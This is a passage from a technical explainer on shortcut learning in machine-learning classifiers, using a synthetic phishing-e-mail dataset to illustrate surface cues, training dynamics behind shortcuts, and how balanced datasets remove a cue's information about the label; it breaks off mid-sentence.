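# Shortcut Learning in Classifiers and Datasets Balanced to Prevent It

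## What is shortcut learning?

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine learning model gets right answers by relying on a feature its designers did not intend it to use. The feature happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, and the model makes mistakes when the two no longer occur together. The fault occurs in image recognition, medical diagnosis, language processing and other fields. It is easiest to describe in a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, a classifier might sort e-mails into legitimate messages and phishing, which imitates a trustworthy sender to get passwords, money or access from the reader.

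A classifier learns from examples, each with a label that gives the correct answer, such as "phishing" or "legitimate". Developers train the model on one portion of the examples, the training set, and then measure its accuracy on a portion they held back, the test set.

A small dataset shows how a shortcut can arise. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026) describes 146 synthetic workplace e-mails set in an invented company. Urgent language appears in 43 of the 69 phishing e-mails and in 8 of the 77 legitimate ones. A rule that labels e-mails with urgent language as phishing and all others as legitimate would therefore be right about 43 phishing e-mails and 69 legitimate ones, or 77% of the dataset. That is 24 points better than the 53% scored by labelling every e-mail legitimate, even though the rule ignores what each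 message asks for.

Urgency in this example is a surface cue, which is a feature such as tone, a keyword, length or format that can correlate with the label without determining it. The intended rule is the relation between input and label that the designers want the model to use. For a phishing filter, that rule is roughly whether the sender is who they claim to be and whether such a sender would properly make this request. A shortcut is a decision rule based on surface cues that works on the training distribution (the population from which the training examples come) but fails where the cues no longer match the label.

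Crossing the label with the cue divides the dataset into four cells, each holding the examples that share one combination of the two.

| | Phishing | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent language | 43 (aligned) | 8 (conflicting) |
| No urgent language | 26 (conflicting) | 69 (aligned) |

An example is aligned if the shortcut gives the right answer on it and conflicting if the shortcut gives the wrong one. The urgency rule classifies every e-mail correctly in two of the cells and incorrectly in the other two.

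Winokur and colleagues did not want any of their annotated cues to settle the label, so they deliberately included deadlines, links and outside senders in some legitimate e-mails. The cues are still strong predictors. A logistic regression (a simple model that adds up weighted evidence) reached 77.4% accuracy and an AUC of 0.894 using only six yes-or-no flags per e-mail: links, attachments, generic greetings, urgent language, external senders and requests for personal information. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example, here a phishing e-mail, above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Not all of that success comes from surface cues, since an improper request for personal information is close to what the intended rule is about. The other five flags are only loosely related to whether a request is honest.

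### Why a held-out test misses it

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random share of their data, which has the same make-up as the rest. If they set aside 30 of the 146 e-mails, they can expect about nine urgent phishing e-mails and only one or two urgent legitimate ones, so the urgency rule would again score near 77%. Developers couldn't tell from either the training score or the test score which rule the model used, because a model that examined every request and misjudged 23% of them would get the same score.

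When a cue follows the label more closely than urgency does here, the shortcut's score approaches 100%, and a developer who sees 99% has little reason to look further. In the NEST-Phish study, a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees) reached 95.9% accuracy using the text of the e-mails. The researchers measured this by cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth, ten times over. A tenth of this dataset contains, on average, less than one urgent legitimate e-mail. The random forest may have learned roughly the intended rule. A language model wrote the e-mails, however, and the random forest may instead have learned phrases that the model happened to use in one class. We can't tell which from the accuracy figure.

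To tell the rules apart, a tester needs examples on which they conflict, and enough of those examples to score separately. Collecting more e-mail from the same source does not help, because the larger sample has the same correlation.

### From Clever Hans to chest X-rays

Psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists did. In Berlin in 1904, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting a horse, Hans, that appeared to calculate, read and know the calendar, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen men investigated and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the horse's performance in his 1907 book *Clever Hans*. When shown a card with a numeral, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the answer, but in only 8% of 49 trials in which nobody present did. In tests with large blinders,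 Hans was correct 89% of the time when it could see the questioner and 6% of the time when it could not. The horse was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the number they expected.

The public exhibitions had consisted of aligned examples, because a questioner who knows the answer moves his head at the right tap. More exhibitions would not have exposed the shortcut. Pfungst also created conflicting examples. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. He reports 26 such trials with similar results. These trials are better evidence than Hans's failures under blinders, because a horse that was merely upset by strange conditions would have had no reason to stop exactly when the questioner moved.

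More than a century later, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, connected the Clever Hans effect to failures that machine-learning researchers had been reporting under various names. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. In their toy demonstration, a small neural network learned to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the arrangement changed, because it had learned location. Classifying by shape or by the number of white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

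Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the kinds of data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitting rules work on the training data but fail on new data from the same source. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set, while the intended rule works on all three.

One of their cases has become a standard illustration. A classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did poorly on scans from unfamiliar hospitals, and they say it had learned to recognise the hospital. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give much the same account. The original study supports a more cautious claim. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where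 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sites reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sites and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so much of the 0.931 reflected the difference between the two sites.

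Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise hospitals, and it correctly placed 99.95% of the NIH images. This proves that the images contain traces of their origin, but not that the pneumonia network used them. For stronger evidence, they built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sites. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at each site, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled data and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, but the rise in the pooled figure is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

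The difference between a feature being present and being used also matters when interpreting probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger model, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If a probe can recover urgency from the activations of a phishing filter, the filter represents urgency somewhere, but its verdicts may not depend on it.

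### Faults that resemble a shortcut

A model overfits when it fits peculiarities of individual training examples, for instance by memorising that an e-mail about one particular invoice was phishing. Developers notice overfitting because accuracy drops on the held-out test set. A model that relies on a shortcut still scores well on that set. Zech and colleagues make this distinction for their own network. They stopped training when results on held-back data stopped improving, and the network's performance fell short only at the outside hospital.

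Label leakage means that the input contains the answer, or something that exists only because somebody already knew the answer, such as the name of a "reported phishing" folder left in an e-mail's header. The distinction between leakage and shortcuts is not sharp. Zech and colleagues mention the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that relies on the tube will find many of the collapsed lungs in one hospital's archive, and quite possibly in every other hospital's, but it will miss the untreated patient in the emergency department, for whom the diagnosis matters most. Testing on a second hospital's archive might not expose that failure.

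When a dataset combines several collections, a word may indicate which collection a text came from instead of whether it is fraudulent. Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026), in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*, combined six e-mail collections and found technical vocabulary almost exclusively in the legitimate mail. They reasonably suspected an artefact and removed that word category along with two others. When they then held out one collection at a time, the average AUC was 0.71 both with and without the three categories, so removing them did not improve average transfer to a new source.

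Class imbalance means that some classes have more examples than others. If 95 of 100 e-mails are legitimate, a model can score 95% without using any cue, by labelling every e-mail legitimate. Equalizing the class sizes prevents this, but the model can still use shortcuts. For example, NEST-Phish has 69 phishing e-mails and 77 legitimate ones, but urgent language is six times as common in the phishing e-mails. With respect to shortcuts, a dataset is balanced when the listed surface cues carry no information about the label.

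Some features that look like surface cues belong to the task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort them out with two quantities borrowed from the study of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. For a feature value $x$ and a label $y$, with $Y(\cdot)$ standing for the label after the change:

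$$PN = P\big(Y(X \neq x) \neq y \mid X = x,\ Y = y\big)$$

$$PS = P\big(Y(X = x) = y \mid X \neq x,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name does not change the verdict on the film. The word "not" often has high necessity and low sufficiency. Deleting it can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but its presence alone does not determine the label. A model should therefore use "not", and the fault to look for is relying on it while neglecting the words around it.

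### Urgency as a hard case

Urgency resembles the director's name on these two measures. Rewriting a fraudulent password request in a calm tone doesn't make it genuine, and adding "by 5 p.m. today" to a genuine payroll notice doesn't make it fraudulent. But unlike the name, urgency is something attackers choose because hurried readers check less, so a reader who grows wary under pressure is responding to real evidence.

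The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes between sampling-induced and world-induced correlations. Sampling-induced correlations arise from how the data was collected, as when only the photographs of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. The correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds is world-induced, because waterbirds really do spend more time near water. A world-induced correlation can still be spurious, because the task determines which features are relevant. The background is a relevant feature for classifying birds by habitat, for example. Similarly, urgency would be the intended feature in a tool for flagging pushy e-mails but a surface cue in a tool for detecting fraud.

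How strongly urgency indicates a malicious e-mail also varies between collections. In NEST-Phish, the urgency flag alone gives an AUC of about 0.76 if ties count as half. Hamid and colleagues measured the frequency of urgency words in their 82,078 e-mails and found a Cliff's delta of 0.027. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random malicious e-mail scores higher than a random legitimate one, minus the chance that it scores lower. A value of 0.027 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.51, barely better than guessing. The gap may come partly from measurement, since NEST-Phish annotated whole messages while Hamid and colleagues counted listed words. The mail itself may also contribute, because much of the malicious material in the larger collection is spam and advance-fee fraud, and ordinary corporate mail is full of deadlines. In either case, a filter that learned from NEST-Phish how much weight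 to give urgency would give it far too much on Hamid and colleagues' e-mails.

People do not agree about urgency either. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of spear phishing (phishing tailored to its victim) written by language models, participants made positive or negative remarks about urgency and pressure, and 52.4% of these were positive. Some participants found that a deadline made a message more realistic, while others took it as a warning. The 30 people who sorted the NEST-Phish e-mails had just completed a training module that listed urgent language among nine warning signs. Each additional one of the six annotated cues in a legitimate e-mail lowered their odds of sorting it correctly by about 32%.

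Whether reliance on urgency counts as a fault therefore depends partly on the standard. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found that researchers object to a correlation on one of four grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise, a human would not use it, or it does harm. Urgency is irrelevant if the task is to judge the request, and, judging by the numbers above, it seems not to generalise. But people do use it, and their trainers tell them to. Whether it does harm depends largely on what happens to a genuine security alert that ends up in the spam folder. In 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* noted that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, so designers have to state their intended rule themselves. For a phishing filter, a workable rule is that urgency may prompt a closer look, but the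 sender and the request decide the label. The 8 urgent legitimate e-mails and the 26 calm phishing ones test whether a model meets that standard.

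## Why does training favour a shortcut when the intended rule would also fit?

A rule that judges the sender and the request should sort NEST-Phish better than the urgency rule, which gets 34 of the 146 e-mails wrong. Training may still produce the urgency rule. It starts from arbitrary settings and changes them in small steps, each based only on what would reduce the model's current errors, so it never compares the two finished rules.

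### How a cue uses up the gradient

A typical classifier gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. If the label $y$ is +1 for phishing and −1 for legitimate mail, the product $m = y f(x)$ is positive whenever the model is right and grows with its confidence. Researchers call this product the margin. Training usually minimises the average log-loss, also known as cross-entropy:

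$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) would affect the average loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. An example's influence on this step is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is its margin. This factor is 0.5 in an untrained model that gives every input a score of zero, about 0.98 at a margin of −4, and about 0.02 at a margin of 4. Examples that the model already classifies correctly and confidently therefore have almost no effect on what it learns next.

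Suppose a filter scores e-mails by adding two weighted features. The intended feature always equals the label. The cue agrees with the label in 90% of e-mails, and its values are ten times as large, perhaps because urgent wording recurs throughout a message. At the first step, the gradient for each weight is the average of 0.5 × label × feature value, which is 0.5 for the intended feature and 0.5 × 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the cue. The cue's weight therefore grows eight times as fast, and because the cue's values are ten times as large, its effect on the score grows 80 times as fast. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form for very wide networks. The cue is learned first when $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$, where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the cue and the intended feature, and $\alpha$ is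 the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label.

The cue's weight stops growing when the model's confident mistakes on examples where the cue contradicts the label cancel the remaining gains on examples where it agrees. By then, the gradient for the intended feature has fallen from 0.5 to $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of each class in which the cue agrees with the label. That is 36% of its starting value when $p$ is 0.9 and 4% when $p$ is 0.99. For a cue about as reliable as urgency in NEST-Phish ($p$ = 0.77), it would be 71%.

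*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of cats and dogs in which brightness indicated the animal did not learn features such as whiskers, although the pictures still contained them. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, produced the same effect in a small network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved a few points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual methods for preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

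### Predictivity and availability

The worked example gave the cue a tenfold advantage in size. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of advantage availability and separates it from predictivity. A feature's predictivity is how often it agrees with the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. High availability makes a model use a feature more than its predictivity alone would justify.

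The researchers built artificial inputs from two hidden features. The intended feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the cue's was the same or lower. They made the cue more available by amplifying it, which means multiplying its contribution to the input. Because the two features were correlated, even the statistically best classifier used the cue to some extent, so the researchers counted only reliance beyond that as bias. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they also favoured a less predictive cue. When the cue had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the intended feature, the bias towards it increased with the number of layers in the network.

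Hermann and colleagues derived a formula for the trade-off in a two-layer network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu$ measures how far apart the feature places the two classes. If the intended feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and a cue has 0.85, their $\mu$ values are 1.28 and 1.04, so the network would become more sensitive to the cue once the cue was amplified about 1.24 times as strongly. The derivation assumes a very wide network and tightly clustered data, and it relies on an approximation. It also shows only which feature the network is more sensitive to, not by how much, and the difference may be tiny at a ratio of 1.24.

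The same researchers tested image classifiers on Waterbirds, a benchmark of waterbirds and landbirds shown against water and land backgrounds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's. Accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much more than it would have for a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour made the classifiers more accurate on these images. This is good evidence that availability matters separately from predictivity.

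In text, availability depends partly on what a language model has already learned. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence is predictable from how easily it can be extracted after pre-training and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. Urgency is probably easy to extract, since a few words such as "immediately" signal it. To judge whether a request is proper, a filter has to combine the sender's address, the role the sender claims and what the message asks for.

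### Simplicity bias

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made the cues equally predictive. Their experiment, WCST-ML, is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test used in psychology. They trained networks on images of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of the four was enough to predict the label. They then tested the networks on images in which each cue pointed to a different label.

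All three types of network tested relied mainly on colour. Accuracy was near 100% when answers were scored by colour, but two of the three types were at chance when answers were scored by any other cue. On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. These differences were smaller than those for colour, but the order was the same across ten random starting points.

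Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions. They estimated each cue's complexity from the size of the smallest network of one type that could memorise its labels. That network had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. In their explanation, many more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. However, their training sets contained no conflicting examples, so the loss did not favour any cue. In most real datasets, the intended rule makes fewer mistakes than the shortcut.

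Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask when that advantage outweighs the rule's complexity. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a description of the rule plus the information needed to correct its predictions. If a rule takes $L$ bits to describe and leaves $D$ excess bits of correction per example, its cost over $N$ examples is $L + N D$. The intended rule becomes cheaper than the shortcut once

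$$N > \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{cue}}}{D_{\text{cue}} - D_{\text{rule}}}$$

Suppose the intended rule makes no mistakes but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut cue. The intended rule gives the shorter total description, counting the bits needed to correct mistakes, after about 2,100 examples if the cue is right 90% of the time, and after about 12,400 if the cue is right 99% of the time.

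To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to sort coloured handwritten digits by value. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. Across all the settings tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More e-mail from the same source can therefore change which rule a model learns, even though it is useless for telling two rules apart in a test. But more data did not always help. When the images also carried watermarks that were highly predictive but hard to learn, the networks used the digits at intermediate training-set sizes and the watermarks at larger ones. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, whereas the real networks shifted gradually and mixed the features near the switching point.

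The strength of simplicity bias also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, which learns features at more even speeds. The task was digit recognition with an extra pixel as the cue. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

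### When the intended feature predicts the label perfectly

Simplicity bias and gradient starvation explain why a model learns a cue early, but they don't fully explain why it would keep relying on that cue after long training when a perfect feature is available. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* and offer another explanation.

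Their simulation is the two-feature example above with noise added. Each input contained the intended feature, a cue ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training set but stayed below 40% on test data in which the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It classified about 90% of new aligned examples correctly and about 30% of new conflicting ones. The model had fitted the conflicting examples in the training set by memorising their random numbers.

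Puli and colleagues explain this through margins. When a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on log-loss gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that give every training example a margin of at least 1. An aligned example reaches that margin with a weight of 1 on the intended feature, or with only 0.1 on the cue. The cue puts conflicting examples on the wrong side, but the model can correct this by memorising them, using weights on the random numbers that match those examples. With $d$ random numbers per input, these weights raise the margins of the memorised examples in proportion to $d$ but disturb the other margins only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. If there are few conflicting examples and many random numbers, the cue plus memorisation needs smaller weights than the intended feature.

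The resulting theorem states that the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the intended feature if conflicting examples make up no more than a tenth of the training set, the inputs contain enough noise relative to the number of conflicting examples, and the cue is large enough. The model does not need more weights than training examples, a condition many researchers had considered part of the cause. In e-mail, names, dates and invoice numbers could serve as the noise. A filter could use these details to memorise the 8 urgent legitimate messages in NEST-Phish without learning anything that would help it classify the next urgent payroll notice.

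Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, had already shown that a max-margin classifier gives the cue some weight if fitting only the conflicting examples takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset. But a model can give a cue some weight and still classify every test example correctly, as Puli and colleagues point out, so they set out to prove the stronger result. Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found linear models nearly unbiased. The difference is probably due to noise, since Hermann and colleagues built their inputs from the two features alone, which left a linear model little to memorise.

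If margin maximisation is the cause, changing the loss should help even when the data stay the same. Puli and colleagues tried four losses that discourage very large margins and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the cell where the model does worst. On Waterbirds it rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the cue is whether they mention demographic groups, it rose from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. Each figure averages only two runs, but all four losses did better than the standard loss on both datasets. Many errors remained in the worst cell.

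### A cause that remains when margins are controlled

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margin maximisation is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the model's output on another. In a very wide network the kernel stays nearly constant, and its eigenfunctions split the output into components that the network learns at different speeds. With squared-error loss, the remaining error in component $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the training time and $\lambda_i$ is the component's eigenvalue. In data that form clusters, components that point towards large clusters tend to have large eigenvalues. If most examples are aligned, the network first learns the components that fit them.

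The advantage of large clusters can outlast training. Lim and colleagues calculate the final weights of a linear network trained with squared error on clusters that lie in perpendicular directions. The size of the weight for cluster $k$ is

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{V + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its centre from zero and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. Consider an aligned cluster with 45% of the data and a conflicting one with 5%, both at distance 1. If $V$ is 1, their weights are 0.31 and 0.05. If $V$ is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. The large cluster dominates only when examples within a cluster differ a good deal from one another, as real e-mails do.

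Squared error does not drive margins towards infinity as log-loss does, yet it still produces this imbalance. Lim and colleagues also studied one of the four losses that Puli and colleagues recommend, which adds a penalty on large outputs. They proved that as the penalty grows without limit, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error produces, which includes the shortcut. This does not contradict Puli and colleagues, whose guarantee for equal margins requires a feature that can give every example exactly the same margin, which no linear rule can do for scattered clusters. Margin maximisation is therefore enough to produce a shortcut, but it is not necessary.

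The proofs cover linear networks and bell-shaped clusters, and the evidence for larger networks is weaker. Lim and colleagues found that in a standard image network the kernel matched shortcut labels better than true labels on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. But they chose those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which makes some match less surprising.

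### A proof for a rule that combines two inputs

In the theorems about linear models, the model can read the intended feature directly from the input. Judging whether a request suits its sender is harder, because a network has to combine pieces of information that may mean little separately. The simplest rule of this kind is exclusive-or (XOR), in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and neither input alone carries any information about the label.

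LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer ReLU network that learns XOR from inputs of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The first two values determine the label, and the third is a cue that disagrees with the label in a share $\lambda$ of examples. The network's weights for the cue begin to grow exponentially almost immediately. The weights for the XOR feature also grow, but their initial growth is much weaker. Before they become large enough to matter, the network already classifies aligned examples, where the cue agrees with the label, with large margins. The gradient from those examples then shrinks, and the XOR weights almost stop growing. After the network has trained on as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without a cue, its accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones,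 where the cue disagrees with the label, as $d$ increases.

The proof assumes that $\lambda$, the share of conflicting examples, shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, so it approaches zero in large problems. If the share stays fixed, the network may recover. In simulations with 100 input values and a large enough share of conflicting examples, some units learned XOR while others kept responding to the cue. In a simplified calculation for a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the XOR feature grows at a rate of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do.

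Their network trains on new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise the ones that conflict with the shortcut, and the gradient from those examples keeps moving it towards the intended rule. The model that Puli and colleagues studied trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 examples and could memorise them. Fine-tuning a phishing filter for many passes over a small dataset is closer to the second case.

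### How little imbalance is enough

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, measured the effect of a rare cue on a language model. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to classify excerpts from 24,862 film reviews as positive or negative. In a small share of the excerpts they replaced an actor's name, using one name for positive reviews and another for negative ones. They then inserted the two names into test reviews of both kinds. When each name appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, the accuracies were:

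| | Original name | Name that agreed with the label | Name that conflicted with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 69.9% | 87.4% | 33.4% |

A conflicting name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every conflicting review. A share of 0.1%, or about 25 reviews per name, was enough to have a significant effect. At that frequency, a name still lowered accuracy on conflicting reviews by 4 points when only 80% of the reviews containing it had the matching label.

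A name that appears in one review out of a thousand cannot use up the gradient for the whole dataset. It probably affects the model because reviews without the name supply no gradient against it, and most reviews with it push the model in the same direction. The model was also only 77% accurate on the original reviews, which left plenty of loss for a name to reduce. A stronger model might rely on such names less, but a designer can't dismiss a cue just because it is rare.

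The reliability of a cue also matters at each stage of training. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid textures over small photographs from ten classes and varied how often the texture matched the class. In one set of experiments, they trained only a probe on the activations of frozen pretrained networks. Average accuracy on images whose texture conflicted with their class was 56.9% when textures matched at the chance rate of 10% in training, 44.9% when they matched 75% of the time and 11.4% when they always matched. Most of the fall came between 75% and 100%, which suggests that even a minority of conflicting examples protects considerably against the shortcut. Blurring or otherwise degrading the images did not help if the texture still predicted the class.

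Park and colleagues also trained whole networks in two stages. After a first stage in which textures matched at the chance rate, the networks classified 30.5% of conflicting images correctly, compared with 8.8% after a first stage with 75% matching. The second stage used images in which the texture was highly predictive. For the networks that started at 30.5%, accuracy on conflicting images fell to 4.7% after one pass through these images and to zero after 48. A phishing filter that starts on balanced data and is later updated on ordinary mail could lose its early advantage in the same way.

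## When does a cue carry no information about the label?

A cue carries no information about the label when knowing the cue leaves the probability of every label unchanged. If $C$ is the cue and $Y$ the label, the condition is

$$P(Y = y \mid C = c) = P(Y = y)$$

for every label $y$ and every cue value $c$. A dataset is balanced for a cue when it meets this condition. In NEST-Phish, 47% of the e-mails are phishing, but the share is 84% among urgent e-mails (43 of 51) and 27% among the others (26 of 95), so the dataset is far from balanced for urgency.

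Mutual information puts a number on the failure. It is the average amount by which learning the cue reduces uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

$$I(Y;C) = \sum_{y,c} P(y,c)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y,c)}{P(y)\,P(c)}$$

The fraction compares how often a label and a cue value occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent. Under independence every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the sum is zero. The converse also holds: mutual information is zero only if label and cue are independent. For urgency in NEST-Phish, the four cells contribute as follows:

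| | E-mails | Expected under independence | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent phishing | 43 | 24.1 | +0.246 |
| Urgent legitimate | 8 | 26.9 | −0.096 |
| Calm phishing | 26 | 44.9 | −0.140 |
| Calm legitimate | 69 | 50.1 | +0.218 |

The total is about 0.23 bits. The uncertainty about the label is just under 1 bit without any cue, so knowing the urgency removes nearly a quarter of it.

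In a made-up set of 400 e-mails with 100 in each cell, half of the urgent e-mails are phishing, as are half of the calm ones and half of the whole set. Each cell holds the 100 e-mails expected under independence, so each contributes $0.25 \times \log_2 1 = 0$ bits. The urgency rule scores 50% on this set, no better than chance.

Equal class sizes alone would not have made urgency uninformative. If 200 phishing and 200 legitimate e-mails had the same rates of urgency as NEST-Phish, about 125 of the phishing e-mails and 21 of the legitimate ones would be urgent. An urgent e-mail would then be phishing 86% of the time, and urgency would still carry about 0.23 bits. Equal classes aren't necessary either, because the cue only has to occur at the same rate in every class. In a set of 100 phishing and 300 legitimate e-mails, urgency carries no information if 20 of the phishing e-mails and 60 of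 the legitimate ones are urgent, since a quarter of the urgent e-mails are then phishing, the same proportion as in the whole set. Equal cells are still convenient, because a model can't score 75% by labelling everything legitimate, as it could here, and no cell is too small to measure.

The same calculation for the other cues that Winokur and colleagues annotated gives 0.24 bits for an external sender, 0.08 for a request for personal information, about 0.02 each for a generic greeting and a link, and 0.001 for an attachment. In a sample of 146, even a cue unconnected to the label would show about 0.005 bits on average by chance, so attachments are balanced for practical purposes. The figures do not show which of the other cues a designer should balance. A request for personal information is the closest of the six to the intended rule, yet it carries only about a third as much information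 as urgency.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose in *Competency Problems* that no single word should predict the label in tasks that require understanding language. They call a task that meets this standard a competency problem. With two labels, this means that $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $x_i$.

Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, so a classifier gains accuracy by treating it as a sign of a positive review. But a competent reader knows that the word also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences, and judges the review by how its words combine. Gardner and colleagues regard the correlation as a fact about how reviewers choose words. They accept that it is useful for sorting reviews, but want it removed from data meant to test whether a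 machine understands how people express sentiment.

To explain how such correlations get into a dataset, they imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased pool and discards some that seem odd. If the writer discards a fraction $r$ of the negative examples that contain a certain word, the remaining examples with that word are positive with probability $1/(2-r)$. On this model, a writer would produce 43 urgent phishing e-mails and 8 urgent legitimate ones by discarding 81% of the urgent legitimate e-mails that came to mind. Collecting more examples from the same writer doesn't move this probability towards one half.

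Gardner and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. Suppose a word occurs in $n$ examples, a share $\hat p$ of them have a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word is uninformative. The test statistic is

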